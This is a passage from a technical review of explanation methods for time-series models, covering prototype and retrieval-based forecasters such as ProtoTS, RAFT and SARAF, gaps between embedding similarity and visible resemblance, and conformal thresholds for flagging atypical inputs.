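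In general, factorising means approximating a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones. If each row of A holds the activations for one input, then

$$A\approx WP$$

where each row of P is a prototype and each row of W states how much of every prototype goes into one input. According to Małkus and colleagues, ProtoFac restricts the prototypes to realistic data segments and tries to preserve the behaviour of the original network.

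This changes the meaning of a match. ProSeNet and ProtoTSNet measure how close an input is to each prototype, whereas a factorisation describes the input as a mixture of prototypes. A fusion beat might be half a normal prototype and half a ventricular one, which is a fair description of a beat that merges the two. But noise from a loose electrode could have the same two halves plus a large remainder that no prototype accounts for. The remainder, A − WP, is therefore part of the explanation. If the network gives a different class for WP than for A, the prototypes don't capture something that the original prediction depended on.

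## Forecasts explained by similar past patterns

A user can check a classifier's match by comparing the two signals, because both are complete. A forecast is harder to check because the outcome hasn't happened yet. A model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, can only match data available today. Each pattern therefore needs a continuation, much as a classifier's prototype needs a label. The continuation may be a curve the model has learned or the readings that followed a similar stretch in the past. In both cases, the explanation holds only if the present resembles the pattern and series that start alike also continue alike.

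### Prototypes that come with a curve

*ProtoTS* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster of the same name that learns such curves. On the paper's main dataset, it uses four days of electricity demand, recorded every 15 minutes, to forecast the fifth. It also receives 22 other variables, such as temperature and holidays, for all five days, since calendars and weather forecasts are available in advance. The match can therefore depend on whether the fifth day is a holiday, even if demand on the first four days looks ordinary.

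1. Convert each variable at each time step into a list of numbers, using separate networks for demand, for continuous variables such as temperature and for categories such as the weekday. Add these lists together.
2. Pass the result through a narrow layer, which discards detail that doesn't help the forecast, and combine all time steps into one embedding z.
3. Measure the distance from z to each prototype's matching vector $\mu_i$.
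4. Turn the distances into weights that add up to one.
5. Multiply each prototype's curve $p_i$ by its weight, and add up the results.

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert z-\mu_k\rVert}},\qquad \hat y=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Suppose there are only two prototypes, and z is at distance 1 from the holiday prototype and 2 from the winter prototype. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the holiday curve is at 100 at seven in the evening and the winter curve is at 80, the forecast for that hour is 94.6, which splits exactly into 73.1 from the holiday curve and 21.5 from the winter curve.

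In ProtoTS, the vector used for matching, $\mu_i$, and the curve shown to the user, $p_i$, are separate learned quantities. They are linked because they share the index $i$ in the formula and because training adjusts both to reduce the forecast error. ProtoTS has no decoder that turns $\mu_i$ into $p_i$, and it doesn't project either of them onto a real day.

If one prototype takes nearly all the weight on a group of days, training moves its curve towards the median demand of those days at each time. But if two prototypes always share the weight equally, the error depends only on the average of their curves. The curves (10, 20) and (20, 10) give the same forecast as two copies of (15, 15), so neither has to resemble any real day. Peng and colleagues add an entropy penalty that favours concentrated weights. An even split adds 0.69 times the penalty's strength to the training loss and a 90–10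 split adds 0.33 times, so sharing becomes rarer but remains possible. A developer can check each curve against the recorded demand on the training days when its prototype had the most weight.

The user also sees only a curve for the day ahead and has no past pattern to compare with the input. Peng and colleagues named their prototypes by hand after looking at the curves and the conditions under which each prototype was active.

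#### Splitting and editing

Using only a few prototypes makes them easy to survey but reduces forecast accuracy, while using many produces prototypes that start to look alike. ProtoTS therefore trains a small set of root prototypes first and then splits them into children. A child's weight is its root's weight multiplied by its share among that root's children. If the holiday root has a weight of 0.8 and its Spring Festival child has a share of 0.9, the child's curve has a weight of 0.72 in the forecast. Once a root has children, its own curve no longer contributes to the forecast, although it still appears in the overview that a user reads first.

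The program next splits the prototypes with the highest average forecast error. To calculate these averages, it counts each training example's error toward the prototypes most similar to that example. Experts can also choose a split themselves, add a root or redraw a curve.

In one region, the six roots corresponded to workdays, non-workdays, holidays, winter, mild weather and summer. An expert split the Spring Festival prototype in two because people behave differently before and during the festival. One new curve stayed active throughout, and the other started on the first day of the lunar year and grew stronger each day. The mean squared error (MSE) of Spring Festival forecasts fell from 0.099 to 0.090. Part of that gain may come from having one more curve to fit, since Peng and colleagues don't compare the expert's split with an automatic one.

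#### Accuracy and the user study

On synthetic demand data for four regions, ProtoTS had a mean absolute error of 0.106, against 0.134 for TiDE, the best of eight other models. Its lead was very small in two regions (0.055 against 0.057, and 0.059 against 0.061). On hourly prices from five electricity markets, its error was 0.218, against 0.238 for the best other model. The input encoding matters more to accuracy than the hierarchy. Removing the narrow layer raised the error on the demand data to 0.143, worse than TiDE's, while removing the hierarchy raised it only to 0.110.

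Peng and colleagues also showed 24 people forecasts and explanations from three models and asked them about the inputs, such as which season the forecast day fell in.

| Model | Correct answers | Usability score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTS | 77% | 73.4 |
| TFT, which shows weights on input time steps | 64% | 29.7 |
| NBEATSx, which splits the forecast into components | 62% | 38.7 |

People could often tell from the ProtoTS display what kind of day the model was forecasting. But each explanation came with its own model's forecast, and people may be able to recognise a summer day from the forecast without any explanation. Peng and colleagues report no condition in which people saw the forecast alone. The example questions also don't test whether people could recognise a forecast that was likely to be wrong.

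ProtoTS suits series that repeat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that irregular series need more prototypes, which makes the model harder to interpret.

### Looking up what happened next

Retrieval-based forecasting uses recorded continuations instead of learned curves. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, introduced a simple version called RAFT:

1. Slide a window along the training series, and store every window together with the readings that followed it.
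2. Subtract the last reading from the input and from each stored window, so that all of them end at the same level.
3. Compute the correlation $r_i$ between the input and every stored window, and keep the m best (1, 5, 10 or 20).
4. Give each of these a weight proportional to $e^{r_i/0.1}$.
5. Average the recorded futures using these weights.
6. Feed this average and the input into linear layers, which produce the forecast, and add the input's last reading back.

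Three windows with correlations of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 get weights of 61%, 37% and 2%. RAFT also repeats the search on versions of the series averaged over two and four readings, which brings out slower patterns.

Correlation ignores the size of a pattern's swings, so a past day that swings half as much as the input can match it perfectly. The values recorded after that day probably swing half as much too, and the formulas correct their level but not the size of their swings.

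RAFT had the lowest MSE on six of ten data sets. It did worse on exchange rates, where its MSE was 0.441, against 0.315 for the best rival. Han and colleagues planted short patterns in artificial series to see whether retrieval helps with rare events. Retrieval cut the MSE by 14.7% when a pattern had occurred once in training and by 9.2% when it had occurred four times. For patterns generated as random walks, the cuts were 31.5% and 16.0%. A set of prototypes would probably leave out a pattern seen only once, but a search can find it. The user can then look up its date and see what else was happening.

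TS-RAG applies retrieval to foundation models, which train on many kinds of series so that they can forecast new ones. According to *Decouple to Reuse* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), TS-RAG searches a collection drawn from the pre-training data and blends the recorded futures of the matched windows into the model's internal representation. A matched window may therefore come from a quite different kind of series than the input. Wu and colleagues show cases where the retrieved window clearly differed from the input, and combining the trend of one window with the seasonal pattern of another gave a better fit. Their system, TimeFKA, stores trends and seasonal patterns separately. This store leaves out the recorded futures, so TimeFKA can't use it to show a user what happened next.

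### Whether the forecast depends on the cases shown

If a developer adds a search for similar past days to an already trained forecaster, the days it finds only illustrate the forecast, like neighbours shown beside a trained classifier's output. In retrieval-based forecasting, the model uses the retrieved cases to compute the forecast. *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as $\hat y = P(o, r)$, where o is the current input and r is what the model retrieves for it.

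In RAFT, every step after the weighting is linear, so one can split each forecast value exactly into a part due to the input and a part due to each retrieved future. TS-RAG blends the futures into a neural network's representation, so its forecasts don't allow such a simple split.

Retrieved cases can be part of the computation and still have little effect on the forecast. Zhou, Schöner and colleagues (2026) tested this on their own system, SARAF, in *Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting*. SARAF averages a retrieval-based forecast with a direct one from a linear layer, then adjusts the result. They removed each part in turn, and also replaced the retrieved cases with random ones. The figures are mean squared errors (MSEs), and the first two data sets contain transformer temperatures recorded hourly and every 15 minutes, respectively.

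| Data set | Full SARAF | No retrieval | Random cases | Retrieval only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.415 | 0.421 | 0.421 | 1.328 |
| ETTm1 | 0.346 | 0.359 | 0.361 | 1.272 |
| Exchange rates | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.402 | 0.377 |
| Electricity | 0.152 | 0.163 | 0.164 | 1.613 |
| Traffic | 0.395 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 2.768 |

Removing retrieval raised the error by only 1% to 7%, so most of the accuracy comes from the direct forecast, which the retrieved cases don't explain. A screen that shows only those cases would misrepresent how the model works.

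Exchange rates are the exception, because retrieval alone did best there. Zhou and colleagues conclude that retrieval is especially informative for unstable series. But using randomly chosen cases also beat using none on this data set, so some of the benefit may come from averaging dissimilar futures, which pulls the forecast towards little change.

How much a model uses retrieved cases also depends on its design. An earlier paper with the same title as RAFT's, *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2024), added retrieved cases to several forecasters. Foundation models improved, and larger ones improved more, but three simpler methods gained nothing on average or got worse.

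In *ICI-Time*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) draw the nearest past window and its future as charts, place the current input below them, and have an image model fill in the chart of the input's future. A baseline that reused the past window's future as the forecast performed poorly, so the image model does more than copy it. The past example influences the forecast, but the user can't see how.

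### Similar pasts with different futures

All these methods match on the past, but similar past segments may be followed by different outcomes. Suppose a search finds two segments that are equally close to the input. The series rose by 10 after one and fell by 10 after the other. Averaging them with equal weights gives a forecast of no change, which happened in neither case.

Training and testing encourage this answer. If a rise and a fall of 10 are equally likely, forecasting 0 gives an expected squared error of 100, while forecasting +10 gives 200 (the average of 0 and 400). The expected absolute error, on which ProtoTS trains, is 10 for every forecast from −10 to +10. A model can therefore get the best possible score and still predict something that never happens. ProtoTS can also do this when it averages curves that peak at different times.

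The natural solution is to show the retrieved futures themselves. A grid operator who sees that one similar case rose by 10 and another fell by 10 can prepare for both outcomes. If the changes were +1 and −1, the average forecast would also be 0, but the operator could rely on it. RAFT and SARAF average their retrieved futures, so their forecasts leave out this information even though the models contain it.

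Readers can easily overinterpret the spread of a few retrieved cases. Even if the real future comes from the same distribution as K independent retrieved futures, it falls outside their range with probability 2/(K + 1), which is 67% for two cases and 18% for ten. The cases are often not independent, because a sliding-window search tends to return the same stretch of data several times, shifted by a reading or two. A display should merge overlapping windows before it shows a spread.

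#### SARAF's approach

Zhou and colleagues measured how often the objection applies. For each test input of 720 readings, they found the ten most similar training windows and compared the 96 readings after each window with those that actually followed the input. On electricity data, closer matches had more similar futures on average, with a rank correlation of 1.000. On exchange rates, the correlation was 0.285, which is indistinguishable from no relation with only ten ranks. Even the correlation of 1.000 shows only that the order was right on average, not that the futures were close to the real one.

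They attribute the difference to stationarity, which roughly means that a series keeps the same average and variability over time. By a standard test, 97.2% of the electricity channels were stationary, against one of the eight exchange-rate channels. SARAF changes the search accordingly:

1. Give extra credit to windows from the same hour, weekday or month as the input.
2. Keep a large pool of the best matches, and select a few that balance similarity against variety, with more emphasis on variety when the data are less stationary.
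3. Average their futures, with more even weights when the data are less stationary.

SARAF's MSE was 3.85% lower than RAFT's on average over eight data sets. Giving credit for matching times helped on all five data sets where Zhou and colleagues tested it separately. Selecting for variety made little difference. Without it, the MSE rose from 0.394 to 0.400 on exchange rates and fell slightly on electricity.

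SARAF doesn't solve the case of +10 and −10. To save computation, it treats two segments as duplicates if they are equally similar to the input, even if they don't resemble each other and have different futures. Once SARAF has selected one of the two segments in this case, it gives the other the maximum redundancy penalty, although including the other would reveal the disagreement.

Every case after the first is also drawn at random, and the score only weakly affects the odds. A candidate that scores 0.2 higher is only 1.22 times as likely to be drawn, so a second run on the same input may return different cases.

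*Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?* (2026) presents PRR, a method that learns during training which stored windows had futures compatible with the input's actual future. When forecasting, it searches using only the past. This training can teach the search to ignore irrelevant similarities, but if the same past can precede either a rise or a fall, searching the past can't tell which will follow.

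### When looking back improves a forecast

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, argue that the benefit of retrieval depends mainly on how long the input window is compared with the cycle in the data. For example, in the repeating pulse 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, a reading of 1 is followed by 2 on the way up and by 0 on the way down, so two perfect matches for that single reading can lead to different forecasts. Three readings are always enough here to tell where in the cycle the input lies. Cakiroglu and colleagues call this position the phase, and a window too short to reveal it "phase-starved".

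They used seven standard data sets, six neural forecasters and forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, and ran each combination three times. In the main test, the forecasters saw only 12 readings. They tested published retrieval methods alongside a control that repeats the last complete cycle, with no learning or shape matching. The cycle is a day for most of the data sets and a week for electricity and traffic. The table shows the change in MSE compared with the six forecasters on their own, so negative numbers are improvements.

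| Data set | Repeating the last cycle | RAFT |
|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | −44.3% | −21.2% |
| Traffic | −36.7% | −39.9% |
| Electricity | −32.5% | −31.9% |
| ETTh1 | −8.2% | −16.3% |
| Weather | +24.8% | +8.8% |
| ETTh2 | +4.6% | +1.5% |
| ETTm2 | +3.7% | +0.4% |

The first four data sets have a strong cycle that all channels share. The weather channels have cycles of different lengths, and the last two data sets have weak cycles or are dominated by trends.

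Next, Cakiroglu and colleagues lengthened the window from 12 to 96 readings and measured the benefit of a small retrieval memory they had built. Wherever the memory had helped at 12 readings, the benefit was gone by 96. They also ran 1,656 tests on artificial series, varying the cycle, window and forecast lengths separately. The window length at which retrieval stopped helping correlated with the cycle length (0.71) and weakly with the forecast length (−0.23). When patterns recurred at random times instead of in a cycle, gains of 7% to 19% shrank to between 0.7% and 2.7%.

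A window of 12 readings is a stress test, as they acknowledge, and RAFT normally uses up to 720. On ETTm1, shortening the window from 96 readings to 12 raised the forecasters' average MSE from 0.332 to 0.834 for the shortest forecasts. Repeating the last cycle lowered it only to 0.427, so a longer window would have worked better.

They also tried to predict from two simple statistics whether retrieval would help in a given setting. The predictions were right in 76% of 84 cases, compared with 69% for always guessing the more common outcome. The difference is six cases, which could be chance.

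The length of a match therefore matters as much as its closeness. If the match covers much less than a cycle, the two segments may come from different points in the cycle, and the user should check that they share the same hour or weekday. If it covers a full cycle, the match may be sound, but the forecaster probably had the same information already. If the series has no strong cycle, even a very close match may indicate little about what comes next. The control's results also show that a method can gain accuracy by consulting the past without comparing any shapes, so the accuracy of a retrieval-based forecast is not evidence that the displayed similarity produced it. A more direct check is to take earlier inputs with equally close matches and compare the retrieved futures with what actually happened.

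## When closeness inside the network is not resemblance in the signal

RAFT searches the recorded readings, so a user can repeat its comparison by eye. Most prototype networks compare embeddings, while the user still compares curves. The explanation is valid only if the two comparisons rank segments in the same order. If segment A's embedding is nearer to the prototype than segment B's, A's curve should also look more like the prototype's. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it rewards embeddings that separate the classes, whether or not segments with nearby embeddings look alike.

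A deliberately crude encoder shows how far the two rankings can diverge. It replaces each segment with its mean:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_i$$

Let the prototype be the pulse P = (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0), whose embedding is then 0.67.

| Segment | Readings | Embedding distance from P | Euclidean distance from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Spike | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.45 |
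| Step | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 3.74 |

For this encoder, the pulse, the spike and the step are identical. The near copy, which differs from P in a single reading, ranks last. The encoder may still classify every segment correctly if the task is to tell busy periods from quiet ones. Showing the user the step as the match for the spike would accurately reflect the encoder's comparison, but the user would look for a likeness between the two shapes that had nothing to do with the result.

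Real encoders keep more than the mean, but they also discard a lot. The heartbeat network of Suresh and colleagues turns about 187 readings into 32 numbers. If it were linear, a beat could change in at least 155 independent ways without changing its embedding. The real network isn't linear, but it also has to give some different curves the same embedding. This is useful when the curves differ only in noise, but it misleads users who care about the difference.

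*A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) offers a proof that similar patterns get nearby embeddings, based on the same weights encoding every segment. The mean-only encoder also treats every segment the same way, yet it gives segments with different shapes the same embedding if their means match. Shared weights guarantee that identical segments get identical embeddings, but not that nearby embeddings come from similar segments.

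### Heads on stomachs and birds matched to cars

Most of the evidence that this happens in trained networks comes from images. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if two image patches are similar for the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this condition on photographs of 200 bird species.

In the first experiment, they started from a correctly classified photograph in which the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. They adjusted the pixels in small steps to raise the prototype's score elsewhere on the bird and lower it on the head. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the picture looked the same to a person. The network now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received, and still classified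 the species correctly. They tried this on 200 photographs with each of the five best-matching prototypes. They moved the match for at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs with one network and in 93.0% with another.

Such noise rarely arises by accident, because crafting it requires full access to the network. Their second experiment, which needed no attacker, applied JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species but not the other 100, as might happen when data come from two sources. For a test photograph from a compressed species, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply when they supplied the uncompressed original, although the two versions look almost the same. One network's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 44.8% when none of the test photographs were compressed. The photographs of the uncompressed species were the same in both tests,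 so accuracy on the compressed species must have fallen by about 71 percentage points. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, which the displayed prototypes didn't show.

An ECG classifier could fail in the same way if most of the ectopic beats in its training data came from a hospital whose recorders filter out mains hum. The display would show a new ectopic beat beside similar ones, and a cardiologist would find the match convincing, even if the network had responded to the missing hum.

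Hoffmann and colleagues also tried two countermeasures. Training on perturbed photographs cut the success rate of the first experiment to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also cut accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% in one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% in the other. Randomly compressing training photographs of all species reduced accuracy much less. Accuracy was then 74.7% with compression and 76.3% without, and the scores varied less erratically. This only works for a nuisance the developer has thought of.

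Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, left the photographs alone and changed the prototypes. They trained ProtoViT, a bird classifier with prototypes, and then replaced each prototype with the most similar embedding they could find in a collection of car photographs. After some further training, the three versions they tested classified birds almost as well as before, except for the smallest:

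| Version | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

In one explanation, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet was its eye's similarity to a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4. Baniecki and Biecek warn that the reasons people readily find for such matches, such as both objects being round, are guesses about what the model has learned.

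The experiment shows that neither good accuracy nor a real source photograph can establish that a prototype resembles the birds it matches. One likely reason is that similarities to about 2,000 fixed points locate an embedding quite precisely, whatever the points are, so the last layer can compute the class from those similarities. The bird prototypes in an ordinary ProtoViT may still resemble the birds they match.

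A prototype can mislead even when it resembles its matches. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes a classifier that separates handwritten zeros from other digits and gets 99.83% of test images right. A decoder turns its four prototypes into pictures. One is a clear zero, and the twelve test images nearest to that prototype in the embedding are all zeros. But the last layer assigns 66% of this prototype's vote to "other digits", so the closer an image is to this zero, the more the prototype counts towards "other digits". The network still classifies the twelve zeros correctly, because the other prototypes outweigh this one.

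The evidence is too weak to establish the paper's view that the prototype is a decoy that drives decisions for the wrong class. The 66% figure is only a modest lean, and one weight in a sum of four related distances means little on its own. The paper's experiment with all ten digits raises more doubt about decoded pictures. A network whose prototypes stayed at random values reached comparable accuracy, and those prototypes also decoded to sharp digits. A clear picture may therefore reflect the decoder's training more than anything the prototypes have learned.

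### Closer to time series

None of these experiments used signals, and the size of the gap may differ there. *Anomaly Detection in Event-triggered Traffic Time Series via Similarity Learning* (2025) is more directly relevant because it studies time series. It compares a sine wave with four altered copies, both as curves and as embeddings. The alterations were a higher sampling rate, a lower sampling rate, a shift and added noise. The paper reports that its network still detected the similarity in all four cases.

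The mean-only encoder would also do well on most of this test, because whole cycles of a sine wave average zero at any reasonable sampling rate and random noise barely moves the average. A test that only checks whether similar curves stay close can't detect an encoder that puts everything close together. The paper's other test is more useful because it also required the network to keep sine, square and triangular waves apart, which the mean-only encoder can't do. The three kinds of wave formed separate groups in a plot of the embeddings. These waves are easy to tell apart by eye, though, so the result is little evidence about finer differences such as the width of a spike.

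What an embedding preserves also depends on the training objective. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lotus* that two motion recordings labelled "walking" can differ in speed and in how they are likely to continue. Training on labels alone does little to make a network embed such recordings differently. They therefore also trained their network to predict the next segment of the signal, and report that its embeddings preserve temporal structure.

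A developer can check a particular model by listing the ten nearest training segments for each input, first by distance between embeddings and then by distance between the curves, and counting how many appear in both lists. A small overlap is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove a fault, since even Euclidean distance and DTW often give different neighbours.

### How much signal lies behind one match

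A display that highlights the matching stretch of a signal can highlight the wrong stretch. ProtoPNet computes a similarity for each cell of a coarse grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it as a heat map. A time-series display can do the same along the time axis. Both methods rely on each embedding describing only the part of the input directly beneath it.

In a convolutional encoder, each embedding depends on a wider stretch, called its receptive field. With filters of width 5, each output of the first layer depends on 5 readings. Each output of the second layer depends on 5 neighbouring outputs of the first, and therefore on 9 readings. After a third layer, the number is 13. For filters of widths $k_1$ to $k_n$ that move one step at a time, the length is

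$$R = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{n}(k_l-1) = 1+4+4+4 = 13$$

If each filter moves two steps at a time, as many do to shorten the series, the same three layers cover 1 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 29 readings.

At 125 readings per second, 13 readings last about 0.1 seconds, but a display that highlights only the central reading shows 0.008 seconds of that. If all three layers average their inputs, the central reading contributes 19/125, or 15%, of the embedding, and the other twelve contribute the rest. A trained network will weight the readings differently, but it can use all 13. A prototype that spans 20 consecutive embeddings depends on 32 readings.

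Suppose a screen highlights a flat stretch just before a spike and shows a flat stretch from a training beat beside it. The two look alike, but so do any two flat stretches. The network may have matched the start of the spike, which lies a few readings outside the highlight, but a user would conclude that it had detected something meaningful in the flat stretch.

Widening the highlight to the full receptive field ensures it includes everything the network could have compared, although some of the highlighted readings may not have mattered. This doesn't help much with transformers, where each position can draw on every other, so the highlight may have to cover the entire recording. A developer can test a narrower highlight by changing the readings outside it. If the similarity score changes, the highlight leaves out something the network used.

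### What each remedy repairs

Projection removes the gap between a prototype and the training example displayed for it. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied text classifiers that display the training example nearest to each prototype but compute with the prototype itself, so the displayed example plays no part in the prediction. In the two models they measured, every prototype lay some distance from its displayed example, and projection reduced that distance to zero.

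They describe the loss of accuracy as minor. On average, accuracy rose by 0.7 and 0.6 points in two designs and fell by 2.9 points in the third. But on one task with two possible answers, it fell from 66.7% to 53.0%, which is hardly better than guessing. Their method also forbids negative weights in the last layer, so projection may not be the only cause.

Projection doesn't make the input resemble the prototype. With the mean-only encoder, projection could replace a prototype for pulses with the embedding of the step. The prototype would then correspond exactly to a real training segment, but the spike would still match it perfectly.

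Using an encoder with a small receptive field solves the localisation problem. If each embedding depends on only 13 readings, highlighting those readings shows all the input behind it. But the encoder may still reduce them to their mean, so segments with similar embeddings can still look different. A small receptive field also limits what a prototype can describe, since a tenth of a second is too short to show whether a heartbeat came early.

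#### Comparing curves inside the network

Another approach is to compare the signals themselves. *Bridging Neural Networks and Dynamic Time Warping for Adaptive Time Series Classification* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns DTW into a trainable network. Its prototypes start as real training series, shortened by merging neighbouring readings with similar values. The network processes the input one reading at a time. At each step, the alignment either stays at the same prototype reading or moves to the next, whichever gives the smaller total mismatch so far.

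The network doesn't align the raw series, however. It first applies a learned linear transformation to each reading, so the cost of matching input reading $x_t$ with prototype reading $p_j$ is

$$(w\,x_t+b-p_j)^2$$

for a single channel, with separate values of w and b for each prototype. If w = −1 and b = 2, the pulse P becomes (2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 2), which is a dip, and it matches a dip-shaped prototype perfectly. If w = 0, the input has no effect and every series of the same length gets the same distance. The transformation at least leaves the order and timing of the readings intact, so a developer can draw the transformed input beside the prototype and show exactly what the network compared. That isn't possible with most embeddings.

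Training can also move the prototypes away from the series they started as, and no projection step brings them back. DTW also makes the network insensitive to duration.

On 40 data sets that Qu and colleagues chose as suited to distance-based methods, their network was more accurate than nearest-neighbour DTW on 34, equally accurate on 5 and less accurate on 1. On one set of ECGs, the two were about equal with 1% of the training data, at 84.0% and 84.2%. With all of it, the network reached 95.6% and DTW 92.4%. These tests measure classification accuracy. Qu and colleagues argue from the design that their model is interpretable, but they report no test of whether people understand its matches.

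Comparing raw values can also produce misleading matches. *Predict Backbone, Graft Dynamics* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-similar" for past stretches that are close to the input under a single measure on raw values but differ from it in shape, sudden changes or rhythm. The forecaster it describes therefore combines comparisons of the overall contour, the changes between consecutive readings and the mix of frequencies.

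#### Showing several neighbours

Showing several nearest training examples helps the user see what the encoder ignores. If the mean-only encoder returns a spike, a step and a flat line for the same input, the user can tell that shape had no influence. A single example can't reveal this, because it may share features with the input by chance. If half of all training segments have some irrelevant feature, one neighbour has it with probability 50%, but five independent neighbours all have it with probability of about 3%.

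The neighbours must be separate events, not overlapping windows. Even then, they can show that a feature didn't matter, but they can't identify which feature did. In the JPEG experiment, the nearest examples would probably all show the same species and contain compression traces, but the user would notice only the species.

### Tracing a decision to all the training cases

Even 50 neighbours are a small part of the training data, and they may not account for the decision. In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (July 2026) asked whether one can write a trained network's decision as a sum of contributions from every training case. They drew on case-based decision theory, which the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1995. The theory rates each possible action by its results in past cases, giving more weight to more relevant cases and never giving a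 case negative weight.

Yan and colleagues took the embeddings from a network's last hidden layer and fitted a linear model that predicts what each action would earn. One can rewrite such a model's score for action a as

$$\hat Q(x,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i(x)\,r_i(a)$$

where $r_i(a)$ is what the action earned in training case i, and the coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ depends only on the embeddings. They tested this on bidding in an electricity market, income records and credit defaults. The inputs were real data, but Yan and colleagues constructed the earnings themselves.

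The fitted model chose the same action as the network for 99.2% of the bidding inputs, 98.3% of the income records and 95.3% of the credit records. The network's own output layer is also linear and learned from the same earnings, so refitting it should give similar scores. The sum over cases also exists for any embedding, even one from an untrained network, so it is not evidence that the network reasons from similar cases.

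The coefficients are harder to interpret than the weights in the theory, because they can be negative. Suppose the embedding is a single number, with training cases at 1 and −1 and a new input at 1. The coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5. An action that earned 10 in the first case and lost 10 in the second gets a score of 10, half of which comes from its loss in the opposite case. Yan and colleagues examined 250 bidding inputs and found negative coefficients for every one, with 44% negative on average. They conclude that the decomposition is valid but that one can't read these coefficients as measures of relevance.

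An explicit rule that used the 50 most similar training cases chose the same bid as the network for 95.9% of inputs, but their scores for the most aggressive bid had a correlation of only 0.11. A rule based on similar cases can therefore reproduce most of a network's choices without reproducing its scores for the alternatives.

The leading cases were not stable either. In an artificial task, the fitted model reproduced the network's scores almost exactly after 500 of 2,000 training rounds, but only about 21 of the 30 cases with the largest coefficients at that point were still in the top 30 at the end. Removing the ten strongest supporting cases and refitting the model had no clear effect on its preference, and removing ten random cases had a similarly small effect.

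These networks were small, and each bidding input consisted of the current load, the load an hour earlier and the time, so the results don't show whether the leading cases would look like the input as curves. They do show that a short list of cases can favour a different choice from the model's. In one bidding decision, the fitted model scored the low bid 7.99 points above the medium one. Yan and colleagues listed three cases that supported this choice and three that opposed it, and together these six favoured the medium bid by 0.70 points. The remaining training cases, more than 13,000 of them, favoured the low bid by 8.70 points. A display could show the combined contribution of the unlisted cases on its own line, so that the user knows how much of the decision the listed cases leave unexplained.

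## Deciding whether an input is typical or atypical

A search for the most similar prototype or training case always returns something, so a separate rule has to decide whether the match is close enough. Most such rules start from the nearest-prototype distance,

$$d(x)=\min_j\lVert f(x)-p_j\rVert$$

where f(x) is the segment's embedding and the $p_j$ are the prototypes. A method without an encoder can use the segment itself in place of f(x), with any of the distance measures described earlier. The segment counts as atypical if d(x) exceeds a threshold.

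The threshold has to come from the distances of ordinary segments in the same network, because training can shrink or enlarge all distances without changing any match.

### Setting a threshold from held-out segments

A developer should choose the distance threshold using a calibration set, which consists of normal segments set aside before training. After training, the developer computes the distances from these segments to the prototypes and sets the threshold so that only, say, 2% of them exceed it. The training segments are unsuitable for this because training pulls the prototypes towards them, and after projection some segments lie exactly on a prototype, at a distance of 0. New segments of the same kind will usually be a little further away, so a threshold that flags 2% of the training segments may flag many more of the new ones.

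Whether an input counts as typical depends on which training patterns the developer chose to compare it with. An ectopic heartbeat may count as atypical if the comparison set contains only healthy beats, but a textbook ectopic beat should count as typical if the set contains beats of every class in their usual proportions.

A single threshold also ignores that some groups of inputs vary more around their prototype than others. For example, normal heartbeats might mostly lie within 0.5 of their prototype, and ventricular beats, which vary more, within 2 of theirs. A threshold of 2 would then classify a beat 1.5 from the normal prototype as typical, even though most normal beats lie within a third of that distance. Separate thresholds would flag this beat as atypical, but they leave fewer calibration segments for each prototype, and a rare kind of beat may have almost none.

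### The conformal p-value

Reporting only "above" or "below" hides how unusual the distance was. A conformal p-value gives the new segment's rank among the n calibration segments, whose distances are $d_1$ to $d_n$:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i : d_i\ge d(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The symbol # means "the number of". If 3 of 199 calibration segments are at least as far from their nearest prototype as the new segment is from its own, the p-value is (1 + 3)/200 = 0.02.

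*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains the guarantee that makes this number useful. If a rule flags every segment with a p-value of 0.02 or less, the chance that it flags a normal segment is at most 2%. This is because a normal segment from the same source as the 199 others is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, and only the top 4 places give a p-value of 0.02 or less.

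The guarantee on the false-alarm rate requires no assumption about the network or the distance measure, but it doesn't cover how many anomalies the rule finds. A useless encoder has the same false-alarm rate as a good one but misses more anomalies.

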